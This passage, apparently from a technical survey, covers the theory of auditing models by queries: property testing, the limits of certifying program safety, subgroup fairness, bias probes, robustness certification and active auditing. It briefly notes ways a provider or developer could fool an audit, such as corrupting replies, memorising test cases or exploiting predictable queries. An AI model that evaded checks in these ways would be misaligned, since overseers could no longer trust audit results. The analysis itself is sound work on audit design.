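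An auditor can apply the paper's theorem, which is not about audits, by using the audited model's answers as the outputs. A class risk above zero then means that the model lies outside the assumed class. The theorem covers only an auditor who samples inputs at random from an unknown distribution, and one who chooses the inputs may do better. It also does not weaken the estimates of violation rates, because, as Müller and colleagues point out, the risk of one fixed model is easy to measure on fresh data. The theorem concerns the hard task of ruling out every model in a large class at once.

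### Undecidability is a different limit

Turing proved a similar impossibility result in the 1930s when he showed that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies this result to a gatekeeper who must decide which programs an AI assistant may run. The gatekeeper can read the code and run it for as long as necessary, but must back each verdict with finite evidence that a machine can check.

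For the rule "never perform a forbidden action", Pérez-Acle proves that the gatekeeper can confirm every violation but not every case of compliance. It can confirm a violation by running the program until the violation happens. To see why it can't always confirm compliance, consider a program that simulates some machine M and performs the forbidden action if M stops. This program is safe exactly when M runs forever, so a method that could confirm every safe program could also confirm every machine that never stops, which Turing's result rules out. One of Pérez-Acle's example programs searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. Certifying that program as safe would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since the eighteenth century.

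The gatekeeper's problem follows the same pattern as the query auditor's but has a different cause. The gatekeeper has all the information but no procedure for using it, whereas the auditor has only m answers, and unlimited computing power would not supply the missing information. Pérez-Acle calls the gatekeeper's obstruction "computational, not informational" and describes the limits of finite behavioural tests as "a different limit".

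The hidden-violation argument and the undecidability result don't imply each other. If a chatbot has a maximum length for prompts and replies, someone with its code and weights could in principle check every prompt, so whether it ever leaks an address is decidable, however impractical the computation. The hidden-violation argument still applies in full to an auditor who can only query the chatbot. Conversely, a program that accepts only one input has no other input where a violation could go untested, but if such programs may run forever, no algorithm can decide for every one of them whether it ever breaks the rule.

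Pérez-Acle's theorem also rules out less than the limit on queries does. Under the theorem, no single method certifies every safe program, but many programs are easy to certify. In his tests on 483,641 short programs, methods that give a verdict only on conclusive evidence certified 98.2 percent for safety and were never wrong. By contrast, an auditor limited to queries, with no assumptions and a huge input space, cannot prove that any model is compliant, even a chatbot whose entire code is an instruction to reply "no". Anyone who could read that code would certify the chatbot immediately.

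So the theorem matters little for a query audit of an ordinary chatbot. It matters more for AI agents that write and run programs with no time limit, because even an auditor with the full code may be unable to determine whether a rule always holds. A time limit makes the question decidable. But Pérez-Acle shows that for some programs, a checker that is always right must run for about as long as the limit, so in the worst case it is no faster than running the program.

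## Property testing: telling compliant models from clearly non-compliant ones

No practical number of queries can distinguish a compliant model from one that breaks the rule on a single input. A property tester therefore only has to distinguish compliant models from models that are far from compliance, and it may return either verdict on anything in between.

Rubinfeld and Sudan gave the first definition in the 1990s, for inputs that are all equally likely. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron, in *Property Testing and Its Connection to Learning and Approximation* (1998), extended it to any input distribution D. The distance from a function f to a property P is the smallest share of answers that someone would have to change to give f the property:

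dist(f, P) = min over all g with property P of Pr[f(x) ≠ g(x)], with x drawn from D

If this distance is at least ε, then f is ε-far from P. A tester is a randomised procedure that queries f and then does the following:

- if f has the property, it accepts with probability at least 2/3
- if f is ε-far from the property, it rejects with probability at least 2/3

Under this definition, a tester may either accept or reject a function that lacks the property but is less than ε away from having it. The hidden-violation argument therefore doesn't apply to testers. A model that differs from a compliant one on a single input out of N is only 1/N away from compliance, so the tester may accept it if 1/N is less than ε.

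For the chatbot, the definition adds nothing new. If the chatbot gives each prompt a fixed answer, the smallest repair is to change exactly the answers that leak an address, so its distance from compliance is its violation rate. The tester is then the familiar one, which checks that the answers to random prompts are all clean. Property testing becomes useful when a rule compares answers with each other, because then no single answer is a violation, and it isn't immediately clear which answers would have to change.

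### Repeating the test

The figure 2/3 is a convention. Goldreich and colleagues allow any error probability δ below 1/2, and repeating the test lowers that probability. The number of repetitions needed depends on the kind of error.

A tester with one-sided error always accepts a function that has the property, so a single rejection proves that the function lacks it. If each run catches an ε-far function with probability 2/3, three independent runs all miss it with probability (1/3)³, or 3.7 percent. A tester with two-sided error can also reject a compliant function, so the auditor has to take a majority vote over repeated runs. Getting the error below 5 percent then takes 23 runs instead of three.

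If a model is neither compliant nor ε-far from compliance, the verdict may depend on chance. A provider whose model gives a few non-compliant answers might reasonably want a stronger guarantee. Goldreich and colleagues list a variant with two distances, in which the tester must accept every function within ε₁ of the property and reject every function that is ε₂-far from it. Parnas, Ron and Rubinfeld later studied this variant as tolerant testing. The verdict may still depend on chance for models between ε₁ and ε₂, but models within ε₁ of compliance are now covered by the guarantee.

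### Linearity in three queries

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld devised the best-known tester around 1990. It tests whether a function f is linear, meaning that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y. This sense of "linear" has little to do with the linear classifiers of earlier sections. Here x and y are strings of n bits, f returns one bit, and addition is position by position, with 1 + 1 = 0. From here on, n counts bits or features, not queries. The tester draws x and y at random, queries f at x, y and x + y, and rejects if the equation fails.

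A linear function always passes the test. Goldreich (2016) states in *Lecture Notes on Linearity (Group Homomorphism) Testing* that a function ε-far from linear fails each round with probability at least ε/2 or about 1/6, whichever is smaller. At ε = 0.01, 598 rounds of three queries each, or 1,794 queries in total, give 95 percent confidence of rejecting such a function. This number does not depend on how many possible inputs the function has.

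So few queries are enough because a majority vote can repair any function that rarely fails the test. Suppose a round fails with probability ρ < 1/6. For a given x, each y gives an estimate f(x + y) + f(y) of what f(x) should be. Let g(x) be the more common estimate. Wherever f and g differ, at least half of the choices of y make the round fail, so f and g differ on at most a fraction 2ρ of the inputs.

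It remains to show that g is linear. Two random estimates for the same x can disagree only if one of two random rounds fails, so they agree with probability at least 1 − 2ρ, which is above 2/3. The more common estimate at every x therefore occurs with probability above 2/3. Now fix x and y and draw z at random. The sums f(x + z) + f(z), f(y + z) + f(z) and f(x + z) + f(y + z) are estimates of g(x), g(y) and g(x + y), and each is wrong with probability below 1/3, so some z makes all three right. For that z, the first two sums add up to the third, so g(x) + g(y) = g(x + y).

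The linearity example shows that a rule relating all the answers to one another can be much easier to test than the number of inputs suggests, even though no regulator will ask a lender for linearity in this sense.

### Better applications must not do worse

Monotonicity is closer to a rule that a regulator might write. Suppose the loan classifier uses n yes-or-no features of each applicant, such as whether they have a job, earn over $50,000 or have never missed a payment, and 1 is always the more favourable answer. Monotonicity means that improving an application never turns an approval into a refusal.

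The edge tester draws a random application, flips one random feature, and queries both versions. It rejects if the classifier approves the worse version and refuses the better one. A monotone classifier always passes. *Lecture Notes on Testing Monotonicity* (Goldreich, 2016) proves that a classifier ε-far from monotone fails on each random pair with probability at least ε/n.

With n = 20 and ε = 0.01, each pair exposes a violation with probability at least 0.0005. For 95 percent confidence, the auditor needs 5,990 pairs without a violation, or about 12,000 queries. The classifier has 2^20 possible inputs, a little over a million, so the auditor queries roughly 1 percent of them.

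The proof repairs the classifier one feature at a time, swapping the two answers in every violating pair that differs only in that feature. Swaps for one feature don't create violations for another. To show this, the proof holds all but two features fixed, which leaves four applications arranged in a square. The current feature's pairs form two opposite sides.

- If both sides need a swap, or neither does, the number of violations in the other feature stays the same.
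- If one side needs a swap and the other has two equal answers, the other feature's two pairs merely trade places.
- If one side needs a swap and the other is already in the right order, the swap makes the two sides identical, and any violation in the other feature disappears.

After n rounds the classifier is monotone. If a fraction ρ of the n × 2^(n−1) pairs violated the rule at the start, the swaps changed at most two answers per violating pair, or at most a fraction nρ of all answers. So if the classifier was ε-far from monotone, ρ is at least ε/n.

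Some classifiers do require the factor n. Take a classifier with 20 features that refuses everyone with a job and approves everyone else. Half its answers would have to change to make it monotone, yet only pairs that differ in the job feature, 1 in 20, reveal the problem. A classifier that approves whenever the number of favourable features is odd is also about half its answers away from monotone, but it fails on half of all pairs. So the share of failing pairs, ρ, is a poor measure of distance. Any repair must change at least one answer in every failing pair, so the distance is at least ρ/2, and by Goldreich's proof it is at most nρ. If 0.1 percent of pairs fail, a classifier with 20 features could be anywhere from 0.05 to 2 percent away from monotone.

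A narrower rule takes far fewer queries to test. If the rule is only that income must never count against an applicant, the auditor flips just the income feature in each pair. The pairs no longer overlap, and each violating pair can be repaired by changing one answer, so a random pair from an ε-far classifier violates the rule with probability at least 2ε. At ε = 0.01, the auditor needs 149 pairs instead of 5,990.

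Suppose the lender quotes an interest rate for each of a million income levels, and the rate must never rise with income. Comparing neighbouring levels can miss violations, because the rates might fall steadily, jump once in the middle and fall steadily again. Only one neighbouring pair would then be out of order, though half the quotes may have to change. The tester that Goldreich describes instead picks a random level, notes its rate, and looks for that rate by binary search, as if the list were in order. It rejects if the search ends at a different level. Any two levels that the search finds are in the right order, because their searches split at a midpoint between them. The search must therefore fail for at least a fraction ε of levels if the list is ε-far from ordered. Each run takes 21 queries, and 299 runs (6,279 queries) give 95 percent confidence of rejecting a list that is ε-far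 from ordered at ε = 0.01.

### How much better a tester could do

For yes-or-no features, a tester can improve on the factor n by flipping several features at once in the same direction. If it flips about √n features, its chance of catching the classifier that refuses everyone with a job rises from 1/n to about 1/√n. Khot, Minzer and Safra proved that flipping sometimes few features and sometimes many works for every classifier, using √n/ε² queries up to logarithmic factors. This is still the best known upper bound.

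In November 2025, Chen, Chen and colleagues proved a nearly matching lower bound in *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^(1/2) queries*. For every constant c > 0, there is an ε at which any tester needs on the order of n^(1/2 − c) queries, even if it can err on both sides and choose each query based on earlier answers. The previous lower bound for such testers was about n^(1/3).

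Their proof divides the inputs into a huge number of hidden regions. In the monotone version, each region has a constant answer. In the non-monotone version, the answer in every region depends on the same secret feature, which helps the applicant in some regions and hurts in others. An auditor can tell the versions apart only by comparing two inputs in the same region that differ in the secret feature. Changing many more than √n features usually moves the input out of its region, so each query checks only about √n of the n features that could be the secret one. Auditors can speed this up by first learning which features they can change without leaving the region, and Chen and colleagues nest the regions several levels deep to limit the speedup.

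These bounds describe large n and fixed ε. For an audit with 20 features and ε = 0.01, the older edge tester's bound, n/ε, is 2,000, while the newer method's, √n/ε², is about 45,000, so the older tester seems to need fewer queries. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the newer method needs fewer only when ε exceeds 1/√n, which is about 0.22 for 20 features.

### Which inputs count

The 5,990 pairs support a claim about the uniform distribution, in which every combination of features is equally likely. Real loan applications are far from uniform. Suppose a monotone classifier's answers are scrambled wherever ten particular features are all favourable. This affects 1 combination in 1,024, so the classifier is still within 0.1 percent of monotone. But if a third of real applicants have all ten favourable features, the scrambling affects a third of applicants.

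The edge tester can still miss violations when it starts from real applications. Suppose all applicants are of two types, and the second is better than the first on ten features and equal on the rest. The classifier approves the first type and refuses the second. If we change the first type into the second one feature at a time, an approval must turn into a refusal at some step, but this may happen only after five changes, at a combination no applicant has. Flipping one feature of a real application then won't reveal the violation.

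Halevy and Kushilevitz's distribution-free testing requires a guarantee that holds for every distribution D. The tester may draw inputs from D and query any input, but it doesn't know D. This requirement can be hard to meet. Goldreich and colleagues test whether the points of a network can be coloured with k colours so that no linked points match. Under the uniform distribution, the number of queries doesn't depend on the size of the network, but they show that no distribution-free tester exists for this property or for the other properties they study in the same way.

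A general distribution-free method can test whether a model belongs to a simple class. The auditor first uses random examples to learn a function h from the class. If the model also belongs to the class, h is within ε/2 of it. The auditor then checks whether h and the model agree, using on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε fresh examples. Goldreich and colleagues reject the model if the two differ on an estimated 3ε/4 of the inputs or more. The method needs a moderate number of examples when the class has a low VC dimension, but learning usually takes more examples than testing requires.

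In *Active Property Testing*, Balcan, Blais and colleagues (2011) study an intermediate kind of access. The tester gets a large pool of inputs from D and chooses which of them to query, but can't make up new ones. They were motivated by cases such as medical diagnosis, where a researcher can test any patient in a database but can't ask whether the same patient would be ill if he were taller. A software auditor can usually invent applicants, so the restriction applies mainly where the provider will process only real applicants' files.

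The loss from this restriction can be seen when testing whether a model is a linear classifier, with n numerical features that follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. For a fixed ε and ignoring logarithmic factors, the numbers are as follows.

| Access | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| Test with any inputs the auditor likes | a constant number |
| Active test, inputs chosen from a pool | between n^(1/3) and √n |
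| Passive test, random inputs only | about √n |
| Learning the classifier | at least order n |

An auditor who wants to assume that a classifier is linear can therefore test this with few queries, at least under this distribution. The test establishes only that the classifier is close to linear, so a deduction such as "everyone inside this triangle gets a loan" could still fail for a small share of applicants.

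Active testing can also succeed where distribution-free testing fails. One example is testing whether a classifier approves exactly the applicants whose income falls in one of at most d separate bands. Balcan and colleagues test this property actively for any D, known or unknown, using on the order of 1/ε⁴ answers, regardless of d. In the distribution-free model, no constant number of queries is enough. Their tester needs pairs of inputs that lie very close together. As d grows, it needs a larger pool to find such pairs, but this doesn't raise its query count because active testing counts only the answers.

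### Reading weights instead of outputs

*Property Testing of Computational Networks* (Czumaj and Sohler, 2025) applies property testing to neural networks, but each query reads one of the network's weights, so an auditor with black-box access can't make these queries.

Their basic network takes n bits, passes them through one hidden layer, and returns 0 or 1. Their main example of a property is the constant-zero function, a universal rule that the network must never return 1. Deciding exactly whether a network obeys this rule is NP-hard (no known method is fast on all cases), even when every weight is known. Their tester picks a small random set of inputs and hidden units, reads the weights between them, and checks whether this small network, with an adjusted threshold, ever returns 1. The number of weights it reads is of order ln²(1/(ελ))/ε⁶, where λ is the error probability, and does not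 depend on the size of the network. At ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, the formula still gives 28 million, before any constant factor.

The distance is also different. A network is (ε, δ)-far from the constant-zero function if changing a fraction ε of the weights in each layer can't produce a network that returns 1 on at most a fraction δ of inputs. (Here δ is a share of inputs, not an error probability.) So passing the test is evidence that changing a small fraction of the weights could repair the network, but the network may still return 1 often. Czumaj and Sohler prove that under this distance, unless ε is very small, every such network is close either to the constant-zero function or to the function that returns 1 whenever any input bit is 1. Both functions are monotone, so their monotonicity tester can accept every network without reading a weight.

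The tester for the constant-zero function loses its advantage when D is arbitrary. For every constant k > 1, a distribution-free tester needs on the order of n^(1 − 1/k) queries. For k = 2, the tester has to distinguish two kinds of network. One kind returns 0 everywhere. The other has pairs of input bits with matching weights, hidden from the tester, and D produces only inputs in which the bits of a single hidden pair are 1. The tester can't tell the two kinds apart from their weights until it reads weights from both bits of one pair, which takes about √n queries by the birthday paradox. Using larger hidden groups instead of pairs moves the exponent towards 1.

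This lower bound doesn't apply to an auditor who sees outputs. In the theorem, each weight and each bit of a sampled input that the tester reads counts as a query. A network that is far from constant zero under D returns 1 on more than a fraction δ of inputs drawn from D, so an auditor who can draw such inputs and run the network will probably see a 1 within about 3/δ runs, however large n is.

### What a pass means for a rule-maker

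After testing 5,990 pairs without finding a violation, the auditor of the loan classifier can certify with 95 percent confidence that changing less than 1 percent of its answers would make it monotone. Up to about 10,000 of its million answers may still need changing, and the certificate does not protect an applicant who receives one of them. The auditor has rejected the null hypothesis that the classifier is ε-far from monotone.

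The edge tester rejects a classifier only when it has found a violating pair, so a failure proves that the classifier isn't monotone. Whether a slightly faulty classifier fails depends partly on chance. A classifier with a single violating pair among its 10 million pairs fails about 0.06 percent of such audits. If 1 pair in 6,000 violates the rule, the classifier fails 63 percent of them, even though it is at most 0.33 percent away from monotone, well inside the limit.

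A rule that enforces monotonicity by queries therefore needs to specify a value of ε, an error probability and a distribution of applicants. It should also state what happens to a provider whose classifier fails but is within ε of being monotone.

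## Rules that range over many groups or many nearby inputs

The loan classifier's parity gap compares two groups, so a few thousand random applicants are enough to estimate it. A rule might instead protect every group that an outsider could reasonably describe, or require that small changes to an application never change the answer. Both are harder to audit than a single rate, for different reasons.

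### Every group in a class

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population split evenly by sex and race, in which a classifier approves every black man and white woman and refuses every black woman and white man. It still approves 50 percent of each sex and each race, so its parity gap is zero for both attributes.

A court faced a similar problem in *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*. Five Black women challenged the company's seniority system, which disadvantaged Black women hired after 1970. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) recounts that the court refused to let them sue specifically as Black women, and that the judge worried about protected classes multiplying.

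The number of groups does grow quickly, since d yes-or-no attributes define 2^d combinations. Nor can a rule protect every conceivable set of people. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassified. The rule therefore has to name a class G of groups, such as all combinations of listed attributes. For each group g in G, the unfairness is

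Pr[x in g] × | Pr[f(x) = 1] − Pr[f(x) = 1 given x in g] |

and the rule caps this number for every group at once.

Collecting enough data is the easy part, because the auditor can reuse the same answers for every group. The main quantity to estimate for each group is the share of all applicants who belong to it and get a loan. With 20 attributes there are about a million such shares. Replacing δ by δ/2^20 in Hoeffding's inequality shows that 3,511 random applicants are enough to estimate all of them to within 5 points with 95 percent confidence, against 738 for a single rate. With 100 attributes the number is still only 14,601. If G is infinite, its VC dimension takes the place of the logarithm of the number of groups, and the auditor needs a number of queries of order

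(VC(G) + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

This formula depends on the complexity of the groups, and the complexity of the audited model still does not matter.

The factor Pr[x in g] keeps the required sample small, but it also makes unfairness toward small groups count for less. Suppose the classifier approves half of all applicants but nobody from a group that makes up 1 percent of applicants. The measured unfairness toward that group is only 0.005. To estimate the shares of a million groups to within half that amount, the auditor would need about 1.4 million applicants. Hsu and colleagues call the weighting a concession to the difficulty of estimating rates in small groups.

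### Finding the worst-treated group

With 100 attributes, the 14,601 answers contain enough information to identify an unfair group, but the auditor can't check 2^100 groups one by one. There is probably no general shortcut, because Kearns and colleagues prove that finding an unfair group is computationally equivalent to weak agnostic learning. An agnostic learner receives labelled examples and looks for the function in a class that best predicts the labels, even if none predicts them perfectly. A weak agnostic learner only has to do somewhat better than guessing.

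To see the connection, suppose the classifier approves half of all applicants. Pick a group g and predict that the classifier refuses its members and approves everyone else. The accuracy of this prediction is

1/2 + 2 × Pr[x in g] × (overall approval rate − approval rate in g)

If the group makes up 20 percent of applicants and none of them gets a loan, the accuracy is 1/2 + 2 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 70 percent. The group with the greatest disadvantage gives the best prediction, so an auditor with a good learning algorithm can find that group. Conversely, someone with a hard learning problem in which half the labels are 1 could present the labels to an auditor as a lender's decisions. Membership in any unfairly treated group that the auditor found would predict the labels better than guessing.

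For other approval rates, Hsu and colleagues derive a version of this identity in which the first term depends on the group's size. The auditor then searches for the worst group at each size in a grid of sizes.

Agnostic learning is hard in the worst case even for simple classes, including half-spaces and combinations of attributes. (A half-space group contains everyone whose weighted sum of attributes exceeds a threshold.) Kearns and colleagues therefore don't expect any efficient method to always find an unfair group. But they note that learning algorithms without guarantees often work well in practice, so an auditor can use them. In their experiments, they used linear regression to search for unfair half-space groups over 18 protected attributes in a dataset on communities and crime.

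Such searches find problems. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that a 2019 study found that common methods for making classifiers fair often satisfy a fairness rule for each attribute separately but substantially violate it for combinations of attributes.

A search without guarantees can support a finding that a model is unfair, but not that it is fair. If the search finds a group that appears to be harmed, the auditor can test that group alone on fresh applicants. Hsu and colleagues criticise treating an optimisation program's failure to find a harmed group as proof of fairness, because fast commercial solvers can wrongly report that no solution exists.

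### When the attributes follow a bell curve

The worst-case result leaves open whether the search is easier for well-behaved data. Hsu and colleagues find that, for attributes with a standard Gaussian distribution, the answer depends on a seemingly minor detail of the groups.

If the boundary of every half-space must pass through the average applicant, so that each group contains exactly half the population, an algorithm can find a group whose harm is within any chosen margin of the worst group's. For a fixed margin, its running time grows polynomially with the number of attributes. The guarantee depends on the Gaussian assumption, but the auditor can test whether the data have the properties the algorithm needs. If they do and the search finds no significantly harmed group, the auditor can certify that none exists.

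If the boundary can be anywhere, no polynomial-time algorithm can offer a useful guarantee unless a standard cryptographic assumption is false. The proof uses a classifier that divides the applicants into thin parallel stripes and approves every other stripe, with a little noise at the edges. Anyone who knows the direction of the stripes can place a boundary along one of them and obtain a group with an unusual approval rate. To anyone else, the decisions are computationally indistinguishable from coin flips, which treat every group equally, so even detecting that an unfair group exists is hard.

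This result describes how the difficulty grows with the number of attributes. It doesn't show that an audit over 18 attributes will fail, and few lenders would produce such stripes by accident. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) observes that most progress has come from collections of groups small enough to enumerate. A regulator who wants a certificate rather than just a search may therefore do best to publish a finite list of groups.

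### Bias probes

When the list has only a few non-overlapping groups, the auditor can just sample each one. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) want the audit to also show where the disparity occurs, without giving the auditor a copy of the model.

The auditor submits one applicant from each of k groups and receives only the differences between the classifier's answers. With two groups, A and B, the reply is 1 if the classifier approves only the applicant from A, −1 if it approves only the one from B, and 0 if it treats them alike. A bias probe is the function that maps each set of applicants to these differences. If each applicant is drawn at random from their group, the probe's average is the parity gap, however the auditor pairs the applicants. The auditor can also average the probe over pairs with particular incomes or ages to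 see where the gap is large.

A reply of 1 or −1 reveals both decisions, so they are ambiguous only when the reply is 0.

The auditor starts with a class of possible probes and queries only those sets of applicants on which the remaining candidates disagree. Ajarra and Basu's Theorem 3.1 gives a lower bound for learning a probe that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of such sets. For a fixed small δ, any auditor needs a number of queries at least proportional to the larger of two quantities:

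- the Daniely–Shwartz dimension of the class, a relative of the VC dimension for functions with more than two possible values
- the star number of the class or 1/ε, whichever is smaller

A probe may have, for each query on a list, a rival that disagrees with it on that query but agrees with it on the rest of the list. The star number is the length of the longest list for which such a probe exists. Each query on that list rules out only one rival, as in the hidden-violation argument.

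The bound applies to learning the whole probe. Ajarra and Basu note that two probes can disagree widely and still give the same gaps. So the bound doesn't apply to an auditor who wants only the gap and estimates it by random sampling.

The method was tested on three datasets, covering reoffending (COMPAS), credit and students. After 1,000 queries, its estimates of the gap were generally much closer than those from random sampling or from reconstructing the model, although reconstruction had essentially no error when it identified the exact model from a finite list. On COMPAS, the method's error was 0.00002, against 0.00005 for Yan and Zhang's method. Both errors are so small that the difference would hardly matter to a regulator. The probe also showed that the disparity was largest among non-white defendants with several previous arrests.

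In another experiment, the provider corrupted answers with probability 0.4. The auditor repeated each query with similar applicants and took the most common reply. The average error rose only from 0.019 to 0.021, while the error from reconstruction rose from zero to 0.074. The guarantee for this defence holds only if the provider corrupts any given reply with probability below one half and similar applicants usually get the same honest answer. A provider that always lies about one kind of applicant violates the first condition.

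### Small changes that must not change the answer

Suppose the loan classifier uses only income and debt, and the rule is that a small change to either must not change the decision. An applicant is vulnerable if some such change would reverse the decision. The auditor wants to estimate the share of vulnerable applicants. Infinitely many small changes are possible for each applicant, so it isn't obvious that any finite number of queries is enough.

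Ashtiani and colleagues study the robust loss, which is the share of inputs that a classifier either gets wrong or would answer differently after a permitted change. They call a model class certifiable if some query method estimates the robust loss to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every model in the class and every input distribution. The numbers of sampled inputs and queries may depend only on ε and δ.

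If the changes to income and debt may add up to at most one unit, the permitted changes form a diamond around the applicant. A linear classifier's boundary is a straight line, which can't separate any point of the diamond from the applicant without also cutting off a corner. The auditor can therefore tell whether an applicant is vulnerable from five queries, one for the applicant and one for each corner. Testing 738 applicants this way takes 3,690 queries and lets the auditor estimate the share who are vulnerable to within 5 percentage points.

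Now suppose the permitted changes form a circle of radius one. For any fixed number of queries, there are two linear classifiers that give the same answers to all of them, although the line of one passes just inside the circle and the line of the other just outside it. Only the line that passes inside makes the applicant vulnerable. If all applicants were identical, the true share of vulnerable applicants would be 100 percent for the first classifier and zero for the second. Linear classifiers are therefore not certifiable for circles.

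Ashtiani and colleagues solve this with tolerant certification, which uses two sets of permitted changes, one inside the other. The estimate only has to fall between the robust loss for the smaller set and the robust loss for the larger one, give or take ε. For example, if the sets are bounded by circles of radii 1 and 1.1, a regular octagon with its corners on the outer circle contains the whole inner circle.

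- If all eight corners get the same answer as the applicant, so does every point in the inner circle.
- If a corner gets a different answer, a change of 1.1 units is enough to reverse the decision.

Nine queries per applicant, or 6,642 in all, now give an estimate to within 5 points. Applicants who are vulnerable only to changes between 1 and 1.1 units may or may not be counted as vulnerable, much as a property tester may accept or reject a nearly compliant model. Reducing the tolerance from 10 percent to 1 percent raises the number of corners from 8 to 23.

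Ashtiani and colleagues call such a set of points a witness set because, for every model in the class, the answers at those points determine whether the applicant is vulnerable. Some very simple classes have no finite witness set, such as the class of classifiers that approve exactly one point in the plane and refuse all others. This class has a VC dimension of one, yet even tolerant certification is impossible, since the auditor can't find out whether the approved point is near the applicant without querying that exact point. A low VC dimension doesn't help an auditor find a lone exception, although it does help with estimating averages from random inputs.

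Witness sets can also be impractically large. If each applicant is described by 20 numbers, a limit on the total change gives a shape with 40 corners, but letting each number change independently by up to one unit gives a cube with over a million. For a neural network that belongs to no known simple class, agreement at the corners does not guarantee agreement at the points between them.

### Scores, and test data the model has seen

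*Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) defines a score as the average, over the input distribution, of a number that the auditor can compute from one input, its correct answer and the model's answer. A violation rate is a score, so the auditor can estimate it from fresh random test cases. The unfairness of the worst group in G combines many scores. The auditor can estimate them all from the same answers, but finding the maximum is difficult. The share of vulnerable applicants is not a score, because the answer to one application doesn't show how the model treats that application's neighbours. A finite witness set removes this obstacle by letting the auditor treat a small batch of answers as one observation.

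Talwar's main theorem classifies distributions instead of rules. It concerns an auditor who sees the model's answers only on test cases that the developer may have used in training. The auditor can accurately estimate any non-trivial score if and only if a small number of inputs carry almost all the probability. To prove that this condition is necessary, Talwar considers two models that have memorised the same good answers to the test cases. On all other inputs, one model answers well and the other badly. The auditor can't distinguish them, so an accurate estimate is possible only if their scores are close, which requires inputs outside the test set to be rare.

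Some real distributions meet the condition. Many passengers will ask a transit agency's chatbot the price of a monthly pass, so its answer to that question matters even if the question was in the training data. In a collection of Reddit posts, 10,000 words account for nearly 93 percent of all word occurrences. But even then, an audit needs many stale test cases. If users send only 1,000 different inputs, with yes-or-no answers, Talwar's formula requires about 770,000 stale test cases to estimate the error rate to within 15 points with 95 percent confidence. With fresh test cases, 82 would be enough. Talwar acknowledges that the impossibility proof assumes a very adversarial developer.

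Extra queries can help an auditor who has fresh inputs but no correct answers for them. Suppose the correct answers follow a linear function in the sense of the three-query test. A model could be close to linear and get the old test cases right by memorising those cases and following a different linear function everywhere else. The auditor can expose this with a self-corrector, which reconstructs the answer at an input x from the model's answers at other, random inputs, as the majority vote in the proof of the linearity test does. Two different linear functions disagree on half of all inputs, so the reconstructed answers will contradict many of the old test cases. The method works only where the correct answers obey a known relation such as linearity.

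## Active auditing: choosing queries to need fewer of them

An auditor using Hoeffding's inequality needs 73,778 random applications to estimate the loan classifier's parity gap to within one percentage point with 95 percent confidence. An auditor who knows something about the classifier may need far fewer if they choose the applications instead of sampling them at random. Yan and Zhang study how much this can reduce the number of queries.

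In this problem, the auditor knows the model class and the distribution of applicants in each group, but not which classifier in the class the lender uses. A large file of applications without the lender's decisions can stand in for the distributions, because the auditor can use it to compute the gap of any candidate classifier without querying the lender. The auditor wants to make as few queries as possible while keeping the error of the estimated gap below ε.

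### Learning the classifier instead of sampling it

An auditor can learn a close copy of the classifier and compute the gap from the copy. If the copy disagrees with the original on a fraction α of applicants, the computed gap is wrong by at most α/p, where p is the smaller group's share of applicants. When that group makes up 20 percent of applicants, guaranteeing an error of at most one percentage point requires a copy that disagrees on at most 0.2 percent of all applicants.

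Active learning can achieve such precision with few queries. Suppose the classifier approves everyone above some income. The auditor queries the middle of the range, keeps the half that contains the cut-off, and repeats. Ten queries find the cut-off among 1,000 income levels, and 20 find it among a million. Each extra decimal place takes three or four more queries, while with random sampling it multiplies the number of queries by 100.

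Active learning needs on the order of d ln(1/ε) queries for linear classifiers with d features, if the boundary passes through a known point and the applicants' distribution is well behaved. For d = 20, the two approaches compare as follows.

| Permitted error ε | Random sampling, 1/ε² | Active learning, d ln(1/ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 92 |

Both columns ignore constants, so the first row doesn't show which approach needs fewer queries. Including the constants probably wouldn't erase the hundredfold difference in the second row.

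### Why the auditor should choose at random

Learning the whole classifier seems wasteful when the auditor wants only one number, the gap. An example from Yan and Zhang shows that estimating the gap can take far fewer queries than learning the classifier, but only if the auditor uses randomness.

Suppose all applicants in group B are identical and every classifier in the class refuses them. Group A contains n equally common types of applicant, and the class includes a classifier for every way of approving some types and refusing the others. The gap is then the share of group A's types that the lender approves, and the auditor wants to estimate it to within 25 percentage points. By Hoeffding's inequality, 30 random queries are enough for 95 percent confidence, for any n.

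A deterministic auditor may adapt its queries to earlier answers but uses no randomness. Suppose there are n = 1,000 types, and the auditor makes 499 queries to a classifier that refuses everyone. A second classifier that approves only the 501 unqueried types would give the same answers, so the auditor would make the same queries and report the same estimate. But the true gaps are 0 and 50.1 points, and no estimate is within 25 points of both. To guarantee that accuracy, a deterministic auditor therefore needs at least 500 queries here, and at least n/2 in general.

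The hidden-violation argument also used two models that answer the audit's queries identically, but randomness didn't help there because the models disagreed on a single input, which a random query almost never hits. These two classifiers disagree on half of group A, so a random query has about an even chance of separating them. The lender must not be able to predict the queries, though, or it could deliberately adopt the second classifier.

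A randomized audit can give a wrong estimate by chance. Its 30 answers also leave most of the classifier undetermined, which matters if the lender may change the classifier after the audit.

For a finite class H, an auditor can also choose its queries without randomness. A random list of order ln|H|/ε² applicants has a positive probability of giving an accurate estimate for every classifier in H at once, so at least one such list exists, and the auditor can search for it before making any queries. In the example, H has 2^n members, so ln|H| grows in proportion to n, consistent with the lower bound.

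### Binary searches along each axis

Yan and Zhang also give a complete method for linear classifiers when each group's features follow a Gaussian distribution that the auditor knows. The method handles one group at a time.

1. Rescale the features so that the average applicant is at the origin and the features are uncorrelated, each with standard deviation 1. The classifier's boundary is still flat in these coordinates.
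2. Query the average applicant.
3. Move along each axis and use binary search to find the distance mᵢ at which the decision changes.
4. Combine the crossings into the distance r from the origin to the boundary, using 1/r² = 1/m₁² + … + 1/m_d².
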